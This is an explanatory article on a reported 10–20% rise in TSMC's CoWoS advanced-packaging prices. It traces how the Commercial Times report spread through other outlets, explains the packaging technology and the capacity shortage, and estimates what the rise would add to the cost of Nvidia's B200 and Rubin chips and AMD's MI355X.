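# How TSMC's reported CoWoS price rise could affect the cost of AI chips, phones and laptops

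## The reported price rise and the packaging it concerns

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, AMD and Apple depend on it. TSMC also packages chips, and its best-known method is CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which joins the processor of an AI accelerator (a chip for training and running AI models) to fast memory so closely that the two work as one part. Citing unnamed people in the supply chain, the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese financial daily, reported on 27 October 2026 that TSMC was considering raising the price of CoWoS by 10–20%.

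A day later, the Indian newspaper Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* (2026) asked whether the reported price rise would make phones and laptops more expensive, but acknowledged that the rise mainly concerns AI processors and that TSMC had not confirmed it.

### One newspaper story, retold

Between noon and 2:30 pm Taipei time that day, at least five news sites in China and Thailand published the claim. Three name the *Commercial Times* as the source: the Thai wire story that RYT9 (2026) carried under a headline about more expensive AI chip assembly; 凤凰网's *曝台积电先进封装拟涨价最高20%，因AI需求急剧攀升、产能持续吃紧* (2026), on the Chinese portal Phoenix; and 许, in *台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, on the finance site Wallstreetcn. 东方财富网's *需求旺盛、产能吃紧！台积电据传拟上调先进封装价格 涨幅最高20%* (2026), on the finance site Eastmoney, credits only "Taiwanese media", but its source is almost certainly the same *Commercial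 Times* article, because it gives the same reasons as the Thai and Phoenix versions in the same order, including tool deliveries that now take six to eight months.

The English-language coverage came through TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, also of 27 October, credits TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and "local media". Business Standard then credited Tom's Hardware and, through it, TrendForce. If the local media were the *Commercial Times*, Business Standard's readers got the claim fourth-hand.

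That "if" is an inference, though a fairly safe one. TrendForce's version, which the portal Sina (新浪网) relays in *台积电考虑提高CoWoS封装价格* (2026), gives the same top figure and the same account of demand spreading from graphics processors to server processors and custom chips. It also includes some material missing from the retellings of the newspaper's report, such as test times for successive generations of Nvidia chips, so TrendForce probably drew on another source as well. But nothing in it suggests that the price came from a second, independent source.

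TrendForce's name may also make the claim seem better supported than it is. The firm employs analysts who forecast chip prices, but it also has a news desk that curates other people's reporting and, by its own description, operates independently of the research team. The credit to "local media" suggests that the story came from the news desk, which had carried a very similar one two years earlier. *TSMC's CoWoS Prices May Rise 20%* (2024) relayed a *Commercial Times* article in which the bank Morgan Stanley expected CoWoS prices to rise by 10–20% in 2025, with Nvidia's approval. The same newspaper had therefore published the same range before, but it attributed that forecast to a named bank, whereas the 2026 version has no named source.

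The retellings also disagree about how far along TSMC is and how much it wants.

| Account | Source it credits | What TSMC is doing | Size | Who would charge more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RYT9 | *Commercial Times* | preparing | up to 20% for TSMC, about 10–20% across the industry | TSMC, other chipmakers, packaging firms |
| 凤凰网 (Phoenix) | *Commercial Times* | considering; preparing | 10–20% | TSMC |
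| 许 (Wallstreetcn) | *Commercial Times* | planning; considering | 10–20% | TSMC |
| 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) | "Taiwanese media" | planning; preparing | up to 20%; 10–20% | TSMC, other foundries, packaging firms |
| 新浪网 (Sina) | TrendForce | considering; intending | up to 20% | TSMC |
| Tom's Hardware | TrendForce | weighing | up to 20% | TSMC |
| Business Standard | Tom's Hardware | considering | up to 20% | TSMC |

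The difference between considering and planning a price rise matters because a company that is considering one can still drop it. 许 writes "plans" in the opening line, in the journalist's own voice, but "considering" in the sentence that cites the newspaper. The opening line therefore presents a possibility as a decision without any new information. In the Phoenix version, TSMC is "considering" a rise for advanced packaging in general and "preparing" one for CoWoS, so the original may also have been imprecise, and "considering" is the safer word to rely on.

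Accounts of the price rise that came through TrendForce give only the upper figure, "up to 20%", and leave out the lower figure of 10%. Headlines then shorten this to "20%". Estimates of what the rise would cost should use the full range of 10% to 20%.

Two of the accounts, the Thai one and Eastmoney's, say that packaging firms are also preparing price increases. These firms, known as OSATs (outsourced assembly and test), package and test chips made by other companies. The claim about them is better supported than the claim about TSMC. SemiMedia's *ASE may raise packaging prices by 5%–20%, above prior expectations* (2026) reported in January that Morgan Stanley expected ASE, the largest OSAT and also Taiwanese, to charge 5–20% more from late 2026. ASE has also discussed its increases openly. According to TrendForce, ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, attributed them to more expensive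 raw materials and the growing cost of investment.

### Timing and confirmation

None of the retellings that name the *Commercial Times* gives a date for the rise. The only date, "next year" (2027), comes from a post on X by the analyst Beth Kindig, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *TSMC Plans Up to 20% CoWoS Price Hike, Squeezing AI Chip Makers* (2026) reported on 31 October. A single post is weak evidence for the date. Kindig may have had better information, or may have confused the packaging story with a separate one about 2027.

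That other story concerns wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25 percent* relays a report by the Japanese business daily *Nikkei* that TSMC plans to raise its 2027 prices for advanced manufacturing by 5–10%, with a further premium of 10–15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered. The two stories are easy to confuse because Business Standard covers both in one article. A customer could face either rise without the other, since TSMC's wafer prices cover making the chips and its CoWoS prices cover putting them together. The wafer rise could also affect more chips, because every chip TSMC makes starts on a wafer and only some go through CoWoS.

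By late November, there was stronger evidence for the wafer price rise than for the packaging one. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), published on 20 November, reported that Taiwanese chip designers had started to receive notices of higher foundry prices from the first quarter of 2027. Packaging and testing prices "have not risen further yet", though designers thought they might also increase. This is some evidence that the packaging rise reported in October had not yet happened. It is weak evidence about CoWoS in particular, because the remark covers packaging and testing in general and the designers are mostly much smaller than Nvidia. TSMC could have agreed new terms with its biggest customers without these firms hearing of it.

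TSMC's public statements are older and less specific. In June 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told reporters that inflation and new overseas factories had raised operating costs and that the company did not rule out moderate price adjustments (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full*). By then, people in the industry were already talking about higher packaging prices for late 2026 and 2027. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, discussed CoWoS on the company's last earnings call before the October report, but the remarks that 东方财富网 quotes are about technology. He said that CoWoS remains customers' first choice and that yields on the largest packages are excellent. The Chinese and Thai accounts quote nobody at Nvidia, AMD or Apple.

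Some price rise is plausible, because TSMC had not ruled one out in June and its main packaging rival was already charging more. The 10–20% figure is less certain, since it so far comes only from one newspaper's unnamed sources.

### How an AI accelerator comes together

Nvidia or AMD designs an accelerator and sends the design to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto a wafer 300 millimetres across, tests them, and cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. A die can be no larger than the area that a lithography machine, the tool that prints the circuits, can expose at once. The industry uses that area as a unit called the reticle size, which is a little over 800 square millimetres by TSMC's figures. A designer who wants a bigger processor has to put two or more dies side by side and wire them together.

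The processor also needs memory close by. AI models consist of billions of numbers, which the processor has to fetch repeatedly, so it spends much of its time waiting if the connection is slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by placing stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to Business Standard. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, so the package has 8,192 in total, compared with 128 in a typical laptop.

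An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that fine and that dense. CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", solves this with an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that TSMC first makes on a separate wafer. TSMC bonds the processor dies and the HBM stacks to that wafer, and the interposer carries the signals between them. TSMC then cuts the wafer into modules and fixes each one to a substrate, a small stiff board that spreads the connections out to a scale the rest of the computer can handle. A fault found only in the final test of the package is expensive, because good processor dies and memory are wasted along with the bad part.

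TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®* page, CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, has a solid silicon interposer that can reach 3.3 times the reticle size, or about 2,700 square millimetres. For larger sizes, the company recommends CoWoS-R, which replaces the silicon with several layers of thin wiring, or CoWoS-L, which adds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest. Wei said on the earnings call that TSMC already produces five-reticle packages in volume and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions.

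The industry counts CoWoS output in wafers, and fewer interposers fit on each wafer as they get bigger. Packaging would therefore cost more per accelerator with each larger generation, even if TSMC kept its price per wafer the same. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 26 interposers of 2,700 square millimetres, or 17 the size of five reticles. The real numbers are lower because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer.

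TSMC does not do all of this work itself. TrendForce reports that ASE takes on some of the on-substrate step and some of the testing. It also describes OSATs moving into the harder chip-on-wafer step, with TSMC handing over some of the simpler products. It therefore matters whether the October report covers OSATs, because if they raise their prices too, customers save less by moving orders away from TSMC.

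The CoWoS price covers the interposer and the assembly. TSMC charges separately for the processor wafers, and the chip designer normally buys the HBM from a memory maker. A 20% rise in the CoWoS price would therefore apply to only one item on the bill for an accelerator.

### The three kinds of memory

Memory prices have been rising for reasons of their own, and the word "memory" covers three products.

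DRAM, which most people know as RAM, is the fast working memory in phones, laptops and servers. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. It loses its data when the power goes off. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply, and CXMT of China is a smaller fourth producer. Their customers include Apple, other phone and computer makers, and the companies that build and run data centres.

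HBM is a form of DRAM made by the same three leading companies, which thin DRAM dies, stack them and run connections vertically through the silicon. Phones and laptops do not use it, and it has far fewer buyers than other DRAM: Nvidia, AMD, and the companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google.

NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so phones and laptops use it for storage. Data centres buy it as solid-state drives. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both, and Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and YMTC of China also make NAND.

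Phone makers have reason to care about HBM, even though no phone contains it, because HBM and ordinary DRAM start out on the same kind of wafer, often in the same factories. A memory maker that commits more wafers to HBM has fewer left for the DRAM in phones and laptops. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash. Apple and Nvidia are therefore bidding for the output of the same few companies. One of those memory makers, SK hynix, forecast in the week of the CoWoS report that the shortage would last through 2030.

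The AI boom can therefore raise prices in two ways. More expensive packaging raises the cost of AI accelerators, which can then raise costs for the cloud companies that buy them and the people who pay to use AI. More expensive memory directly raises the cost of making phones and laptops, because they all contain DRAM and flash. 许 links the two by suggesting that the CoWoS price rise could make iPhones and MacBooks more expensive, but the Thai, Phoenix and Eastmoney versions of the same newspaper story don't include this suggestion.

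## Why packaging capacity is short enough for TSMC to charge more

TSMC can charge more for CoWoS only if its customers would rather pay than wait or go elsewhere. In July 2026, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A company that has processor dies and HBM but no slot on a packaging line has no accelerator to sell, so it may well pay 10–20% more for a slot.

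### What slows the packaging lines

As packages grow, TSMC gets fewer from each wafer. The table gives a rough count by treating the interposers as squares on a grid centred on a 300-millimetre wafer, because TSMC cuts them apart in straight lines. It ignores the width of the cuts and the unusable rim, and takes one reticle as 818 square millimetres, based on TSMC's figure of 2,700 square millimetres for 3.3 reticles.

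| Interposer size in reticles | Width of a square | Most the area allows | Whole squares that fit | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 52 mm | 26 | 16 | 61% |
| 5 | 64 mm | 17 | 12 | 69% |
| 9 | 86 mm | 9 | 5 | 52% |
| 14 | 107 mm | 6 | 2 | 32% |

The number of square interposers that fit on a wafer falls from 16 to five as the package grows from 3.3 to nine reticles. Much of that drop is harmless, because a nine-reticle package holds nearly three times as much silicon, so a customer needs fewer of them for the same amount of computing. The rest is wasted wafer area. Five-reticle squares fit the circle quite well, but nine-reticle ones leave almost half the wafer unused. At 14 reticles, a block of four squares would overhang the edge by just over a millimetre at each corner, so only two fit. Oblong interposers would give different counts, and TSMC can pick shapes that fit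 better. Faults also waste more of the wafer when packages are big, since one bad site loses a sixteenth of its output at 3.3 reticles and a fifth at nine.

The machines also finish fewer packages an hour. *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, attributes this to larger chips and more HBM. For example, bonding the ten dies and stacks of a Blackwell package takes ten placements. A package with twice as many would take 20, so the same machine would finish half as many packages an hour.

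Testing also adds to the strain on packaging firms because AI chips take longer to test than earlier products, according to 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026). Wei said in July that some customers' products needed more testers, that testers were in short supply, and that TSMC was spending more on them. Estimates of CoWoS capacity in wafers per month don't account for this problem. A line could have room to assemble all its wafers and still ship late because packages are waiting for a tester.

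TSMC can't add packaging capacity quickly. New tools now take 6–8 months to arrive, up from 3–6, and engineers must then install and qualify them. New plants take even longer, which better explains why the shortage lasts for years. According to HardverFokusz.hu, a new plant needs three years to reach full output.

In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. On the October earnings call, he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, Wallstreetcn).

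中财网's *涨价来了！台积电CoWoS拟提价10%~20% AI 封测产能紧缺 客户优先保交期* (2026) adds that TSMC placed this year's tool orders without renegotiating prices. It also describes customers who have no time to haggle and will order from anyone who can promise a delivery date. These customers may be chipmakers buying machines, since the remark comes straight after the tool delivery times. If they are Nvidia and AMD instead, the remark is strong evidence of TSMC's pricing power.

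### Who wants the capacity

Nvidia had reserved more than half of CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen's December 2025 report, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Tom's Hardware attributes the pressure on TSMC's lines to two generations of Nvidia's chips, Blackwell and the newer Rubin.

AMD, custom AI chip designers and server processor makers therefore share less than half of the capacity. 许 also lists Broadcom and MediaTek, which help other companies design custom chips, among TSMC's major customers.

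A lower figure for Nvidia, 22%, which TrendForce cites from CNBC, is an analysts' estimate of Nvidia's share of TSMC's total revenue in 2026, most of which comes from wafers. The estimate also looks dated, because it puts Nvidia's spending at $33 billion, which implies total revenue of $150 billion. TSMC's results and fourth-quarter forecast now point to about $176 billion.

Server processors, or CPUs, are the newest source of demand. Wei said in July that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, are making CPUs prominent again in AI data centres. Nearly all the companies that design these CPUs are TSMC customers. According to the October reports of a price rise, CPUs now need CoWoS too, so they compete with accelerators for the same packaging lines.

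Some of this demand may be inflated, because customers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. Wei joked in July that every customer tells the truth but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC assumes customers need less than they request, and checks whether the data centres are being built. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, and Wei said the findings were good. Inflated orders are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shortage, though TSMC has a reason to present demand as real because it wants to justify its own spending.

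### How many wafers TSMC can package

The most widely repeated estimate of TSMC's packaging capacity is more than 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and more than 200,000 in 2027. 许 attributes it to the *Commercial Times*, 中财网 credits the same numbers to unnamed analysts, and HardverFokusz.hu describes the 2027 figure as TSMC's own target. All three are probably repeating one estimate. The wording suggests that TSMC will reach these rates at some point in each year, so the average for each year would be lower.

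TSMC groups packaging with testing, mask-making and other items, which together take 10–20% of its capital budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion in 2026. When an analyst asked in July for the packaging figure alone, Wei declined to give it because TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is.

Another pair of estimates puts capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027, but it's unclear who made them or what they measure. Yearly averaging could explain the lower figure for 2026, because capacity that climbs to 130,000 by December will average less over the year. It wouldn't explain 2027, when the average would be higher than the *Commercial Times* figure for peak capacity, unless "more than 200,000" means more than 227,000. One pair might also include wafers that other firms package for TSMC. The *Commercial Times* figures are safer to use, because at least their publisher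 is known.

The choice matters because one pair implies growth of about 54% and the other 114%. Even 54% growth would give customers only 15% more packages if every package grew from 3.3 to five reticles over the same period. The grid above would then give at most 2.1 million packages a month in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027, though each package would be about 50% larger.

### Where else customers can go

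The best-known alternative is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges, set into the substrate beneath the edges of neighbouring dies, which alone carry the densest wiring. Small bridges waste little of a round wafer, so EMIB avoids the geometry problem that CoWoS has with very large packages. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges.

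When analysts asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei welcomed it, saying the technology looked good "according to the newspaper" and would take some of the load off TSMC. Chen (2026), in *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy*, read this as a rejection of the idea that rival packaging threatens the company. This makes sense because wafers are most of TSMC's business, and a customer that moves its packaging to Intel can still buy its processor dies from TSMC. That customer would still pay TSMC's wafer prices, including the rise reported for 2027. If TSMC is happy for rivals to take some packaging orders, it has little reason to fear losing a few by raising its price.

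Another analyst asked whether packaging might help Intel win wafer business too. Wei replied that the two businesses are separate, and that otherwise ASE would have become a foundry competitor by now. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Intel runs a leading-edge foundry and ASE doesn't. A customer that comes to trust Intel's packaging could later give it some wafer orders, and that risk is a reason for TSMC not to raise its prices too far.

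In October Wei put more emphasis on TSMC's lead, telling analysts that no other company seemed able to produce five-reticle packages in volume. Wei did call rivals' technology competitive, according to 金融界. Wei had an interest in promoting TSMC's product, and the claim covers only the largest packages. When an analyst then asked whether TSMC would step in if a rival failed to deliver, Wei avoided a direct answer, saying only that getting customers' products to market came first.

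Switching to Intel's EMIB also takes time because it needs a different substrate and different wiring between the dies, and the customer has to test the whole package again with its HBM. Nvidia or AMD could plan a future chip around EMIB much more easily than they could move one already in production, so Intel does little to limit what TSMC can charge in 2027.

OSATs are a more immediate option, and customers already use them. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, wrote in March that ASE was growing mainly because TSMC was short of CoWoS capacity and was sending work out. Zeng expected the OSAT industry as a whole to grow by 15% in 2026. Chen and Chen reported that ASE, its American rival Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC were all adding capacity. According to DIGITIMES's *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms*, Nvidia's requirements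 were part of the reason TSMC was sending work out.

OSATs are not a cheap alternative, though. Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that packaging firms were already raising their prices by the end of July.

三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026) predicts that orders will also spill over to two second-tier Taiwanese packagers, OSE and Greatek, because the leading firms are full. They are more likely to get simpler work that ASE no longer has room for than to assemble the next Nvidia accelerator. That still helps a little by freeing space at ASE.

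In October, TSMC also brought in GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, to support CoWoS, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC ordered $2 billion of silicon interposers from GlobalFoundries, and described the order as the first time that production of this key CoWoS part had moved to the United States. The deal should relieve one step of the process, but it doesn't speed up bonding or testing. It also doesn't give Nvidia another seller to bargain with, because TSMC is buying the interposers.

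The same goes for CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), TSMC's planned way of building very large packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. A square panel 300 millimetres across would hold nine of the nine-reticle squares in the table, compared with five on a wafer, even though the panel's area is only 27% larger. In October Wei presented CoPoS as a way to control future costs. It is almost certainly the cheaper alternative that he had said in July would need about another year to mature. CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026) reported that volume production would start only after that. Industry standards for panels and glass substrates were still emerging, according to TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report*, which could delay CoPoS further.

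### How long TSMC can keep charging more

A shortage lets TSMC raise prices, but TSMC still has to decide by how much. In July Wei told analysts that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise prices, and that customers could not survive increases of four or five times. He also said of gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, "The higher, the better, of course."

Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly on its October call. A rise of 10–20% would fit both this firmer tone and the earlier one, because it is far below the fourfold increases that Wei ruled out, and customers with few alternatives could probably bear it.

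The planned expansion is unlikely to end TSMC's power to charge more in 2027. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said that the outlook had become stronger. CoWoS capacity would grow by about 54% between 2026 and 2027 on the *Commercial Times* figures. That is close to the forecast revenue growth, which suggests that TSMC's lines would be about as full at the end of 2027 as they are now, though the comparison is rough because revenue also rises with prices. If the estimate of 227,000 wafers is right, the shortage could ease during 2027.

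TSMC is also expanding the supply of dies that need packaging. It expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027. Two new 3-nanometre plants, in Tainan and Arizona, should start production the same year. Many of these chips will go into phones, which don't use CoWoS, but the AI processors among them will increase demand for it.

New supply looks unlikely to seriously weaken TSMC's position until 2028 at the earliest. By then, CoPoS should have matured, OSATs will have had time to fill their new lines, and customers could have designed chips for EMIB. TSMC also plans 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, including both chip factories and packaging plants. Those that need three years to reach full output won't ease the shortage much before 2029.

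Weaker demand could end the shortage sooner. Wei expects demand to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but said he was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then.

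## What a 10–20% rise adds to the cost of an Nvidia or AMD chip

A 20% rise in the CoWoS price would add about $220 to the roughly $6,400 cost of making Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell accelerator that sells for $30,000–40,000. The increase on an AMD accelerator would probably be smaller in dollars but larger as a share of the price, because AMD seems to earn much less per chip.

To work this out for any chip, call its production cost C and packaging's share of that cost s. If the price of packaging rises by a fraction h, then

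added cost = s × h × C

and if the selling price P stays the same, the gross margin falls by

s × h × C ÷ P

The packaging cost of one chip is s × C, so the added cost depends only on that figure and the size of the rise. TSMC, Nvidia and AMD don't publish the packaging cost, so any calculation of the added cost relies on outside estimates.

### What a B200 costs to make

The most useful public breakdown is *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI ran a simulation over plausible ranges for each input, such as $14–17 per gigabyte for HBM. The inputs reflect 2025 prices. The news site gentic.news puts the total production cost at $5,700–7,300.

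| Part | B200 cost | Share of B200 cost | Share with losses spread over dies and HBM | Share across four designers' chips, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | 57% | 63% (54–73%) |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 17% | 15% (9–22%) |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | – | – |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% | 18% | 13% (9–19%) |
| Board, power parts, final assembly and test | $500 | 8% | 8% | 10% (7–12%) |

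The $500 is the total minus the other items. The last column comes from a later Epoch AI dataset on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators, which includes the losses in the cost of the dies and HBM and counts the substrate in the bottom row. Packaging's share across these chips fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025, while HBM's rose from 52% to 63%.

The losses are the least certain item, ranging from $420 to $1,700. A loss of $1,000 on $3,800 of dies and memory implies that about 79% of packages pass their final test. If that share rose to 90%, Nvidia would save about $580 per chip, more than twice what a 20% price rise would cost it. Wei said in October that yields on the largest packages are excellent, so some of this saving may already have happened.

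A higher CoWoS price wouldn't raise the cost of the scrapped dies and memory. It also wouldn't add a separate cost for failed packaging work, which Epoch AI's estimate already includes because it divides TSMC's packaging revenue by the number of good packages.

### How reliable the $1,100 is

Epoch AI reached the packaging figure by estimating how much of TSMC's revenue comes from CoWoS, assigning part of it to Nvidia, and dividing that part by 4.5–5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia's share is a weak point in the estimate because Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity, while its *Methodology*, which explains the later dataset, puts the figure for 2025 at 58.5%. Changing only that share would lower the packaging cost to about $970 per chip.

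Calculating from the price of a wafer gives a similar answer. Epoch AI prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version that the B200 uses, at $17,000. The chip's two processor dies and eight HBM stacks cover about 2,570 square millimetres, so its interposer is probably close to the 3.3-reticle size. About 16 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, so each package would cost about $1,060, or $1,340 per good package if 79% pass.

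TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) gives a much lower wafer price. It relayed a *Commercial Times* report in April that the average CoWoS wafer sells for around $10,000. At that price, a B200 package would cost about $625 before accounting for failures. Simpler packages probably pull the average down, but they don't explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI's average across the four designers is close to $15,000. The two estimates may cover different steps of the process, or one of them may be wrong. The lower estimate deserves some weight because the same newspaper reported the price rise.

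| B200 packaging bill | Added at 10% | Added at 20% | Share of $6,400 cost | Share of $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $625 | $63 | $125 | 1.0–2.0% | 0.2–0.4% |
| $1,100 | $110 | $220 | 1.7–3.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
| $1,340 | $134 | $268 | 2.1–4.2% | 0.4–0.8% |

The selling price is uncertain too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $30,000–40,000 but later said prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell the chip on its own, according to Tom's Hardware. A 20% rise in the CoWoS price would equal 0.7% of the chip's selling price at $30,000 and about 0.55% at $40,000.

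许 warned that the rise would either squeeze Nvidia's gross margin or make its customers pay more. If Nvidia absorbed the increase, its gross margin on a B200 sold at $35,000 would fall only slightly, from 81.7% to 81.4% after a 10% rise or 81.1% after a 20% rise. But if Nvidia can't get a packaging slot for that chip, it loses about $28,600 of gross profit, 130 times the $220 that a 20% rise would add to the chip's cost.

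The added cost would be higher if the rise also covered the substrate and testing. Epoch AI's $1,100 should already include whatever TSMC bills as packaging, but OSATs may charge more for their share of the work. If the $500 in the bottom row also rose by 10–20%, the total added cost would be $160–320, or at most 5% of the chip's cost and 0.9% of its price. This is an upper limit because the row includes circuit boards and power parts unrelated to CoWoS.

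The separate 5–10% rise in wafer prices reported for 2027 would add roughly $60–110 to a B200, including the dies lost in failed packages.

### An AMD example

The MI355X was AMD's top accelerator until July 2026. Chips in its series, the MI350, have CoWoS-S packaging and 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the same generation of HBM as the B200, according to TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350*. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000, compared with $17,000 for CoWoS-L, and assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages pass.

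Even if the MI355X's interposer is as large as CoWoS-S allows, about 16 should fit on a wafer. Packaging would then cost about $770 per good chip. The HBM would cost $4,320 at the B200's price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI allows about $800 for the board and other auxiliary parts. The total is about $5,900, excluding the processor dies.

A 10% rise in the price of CoWoS would therefore add about $77 to the cost of an MI355X, and a 20% rise would add about $154. These increases are at most 1.3% and 2.6% of the chip's cost, and the percentages would be lower with the processor dies included in that cost.

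The rise as a share of AMD's chip prices is harder to work out because those prices vary by customer and some deals include large rebates. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes equity-based rebates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that work as discounts. As an illustration, if AMD received $17,500 for an MI355X, half the B200 price used above, the rise would equal 0.4–0.9% of that amount.

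Estimates for AMD provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and made about $7.2 billion in revenue from its Instinct accelerators. At $12,000 a wafer, AMD's packaging bill would have been about $660 million. A rise of 10–20% would have added $66–132 million, or 0.9–1.8% of Instinct revenue.

That is probably too high, because the 55,000 wafers include packaging for chips that brought in no revenue in 2025. AMD sold some of them in early 2026, still had others in stock in March, and wrote down the value of some chips that US export rules kept out of China. The per-chip estimate also suggests the figure is too high. An extra $154 would be 1.8% of the price only if AMD sold an MI355X for about $8,600, and its memory, packaging and auxiliary parts alone cost $5,900.

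Still, the accounts support the view that AMD has less room than Nvidia to absorb the rise. AMD earned about $130,000 in revenue per CoWoS wafer it used. A wafer of Nvidia's B200s would bring in about $440,000 if 79% of its 16 packages pass and sell for $35,000 each.

AMD could also face a second packaging charge. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes how TSMC uses a bonding method called SoIC to stack the processor dies of the MI300X, an earlier AMD accelerator, on other dies before the stacks go onto the CoWoS interposer. The MI350 series also stacks its dies. Some versions of the October report refer to advanced packaging in general. If the rise covers SoIC, AMD's added cost would be higher than $77–154.

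### Larger packages and complete racks

Newer chips need more packaging. Epoch AI assumes that packaging costs 25–40% more for Blackwell Ultra than for its predecessor, the B200. Packaging would then cost about $1,375–1,540 per chip, and a 10–20% price rise would add $140–310.

Estimates for Rubin, the next generation, usually give the price of a chip or a rack but not the cost of packaging. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected Rubin to use more CoWoS wafers. If its interposer were five reticles, the largest size in volume production, about 12 would fit on a wafer. At $17,000 a wafer, each good package would cost about $1,400 if none failed, or $1,770 if a fifth failed. A 10–20% price rise would therefore add about $140–350 per package.

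Nvidia also charges more for Rubin. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge big cloud companies $55,000 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The added cost would be 0.3–0.6% of that price, the same share as for a B200.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a *Commercial Times* report that plans for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, remain focused on two processor dies. Rumours had described a much larger package with four dies and 16 HBM stacks. If that package had needed nine reticles, only about five would have fitted on a wafer, at $3,400 each before counting failures, and a 20% price rise would have added $680 to each.

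AMD is also moving towards more expensive packaging. Its new MI455X uses CoWoS-L, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026). At Epoch AI's wafer prices, switching from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L costs AMD 42% more per wafer, which is more than twice the largest rise TSMC is reportedly considering.

Selling accelerators in racks makes the rise smaller relative to the sale, because the buyer also pays for processors, networking, cooling and storage. A rack of Nvidia's new system, the VR200 NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips and 36 Vera CPUs. Estimates of what it costs differ by more than $1 million:

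| Bank | VR200 rack | Previous rack (GB300) |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | about $4 million |
| Wells Fargo | $8.34 million | $4.23 million |
| Bernstein | $9.1 million | – |

The Korean business newspaper Money Today (2026) reported the Wells Fargo estimate in August as a component cost. Tom's Hardware's headline similarly describes the Morgan Stanley figure as the cost of building the rack, but the article makes clear that it is the price cloud companies would pay. Wells Fargo's figure is so close to Morgan Stanley's that it is probably also a price, or includes Nvidia's markup on the chips.

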